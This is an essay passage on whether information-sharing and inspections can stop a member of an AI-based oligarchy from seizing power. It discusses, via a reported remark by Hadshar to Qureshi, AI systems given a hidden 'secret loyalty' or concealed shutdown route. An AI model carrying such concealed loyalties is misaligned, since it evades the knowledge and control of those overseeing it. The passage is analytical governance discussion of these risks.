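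Information helps only if there is still time to act on it. The Saudi princes had time to react to Mohammed bin Salman's rise, though they did not use it. If a member of an AI-based oligarchy could become unbeatable within a few days, even a perfect monthly report would come too late. Unequal information would be worse, because a member who could read everyone else's messages while hiding his own could stop the others from ever forming a coalition against him.

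Inspections may even remove a check on seizing power. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-intentioned company might give its systems a secret loyalty so that it could deactivate them if the government misused them to seize power. Inspectors who found and removed the loyalty would also remove that protection. An oligarch might similarly keep a hidden way to shut down the shared system to protect himself from his partners. It would deter them only if they knew about it, but then they could look for it and remove it.
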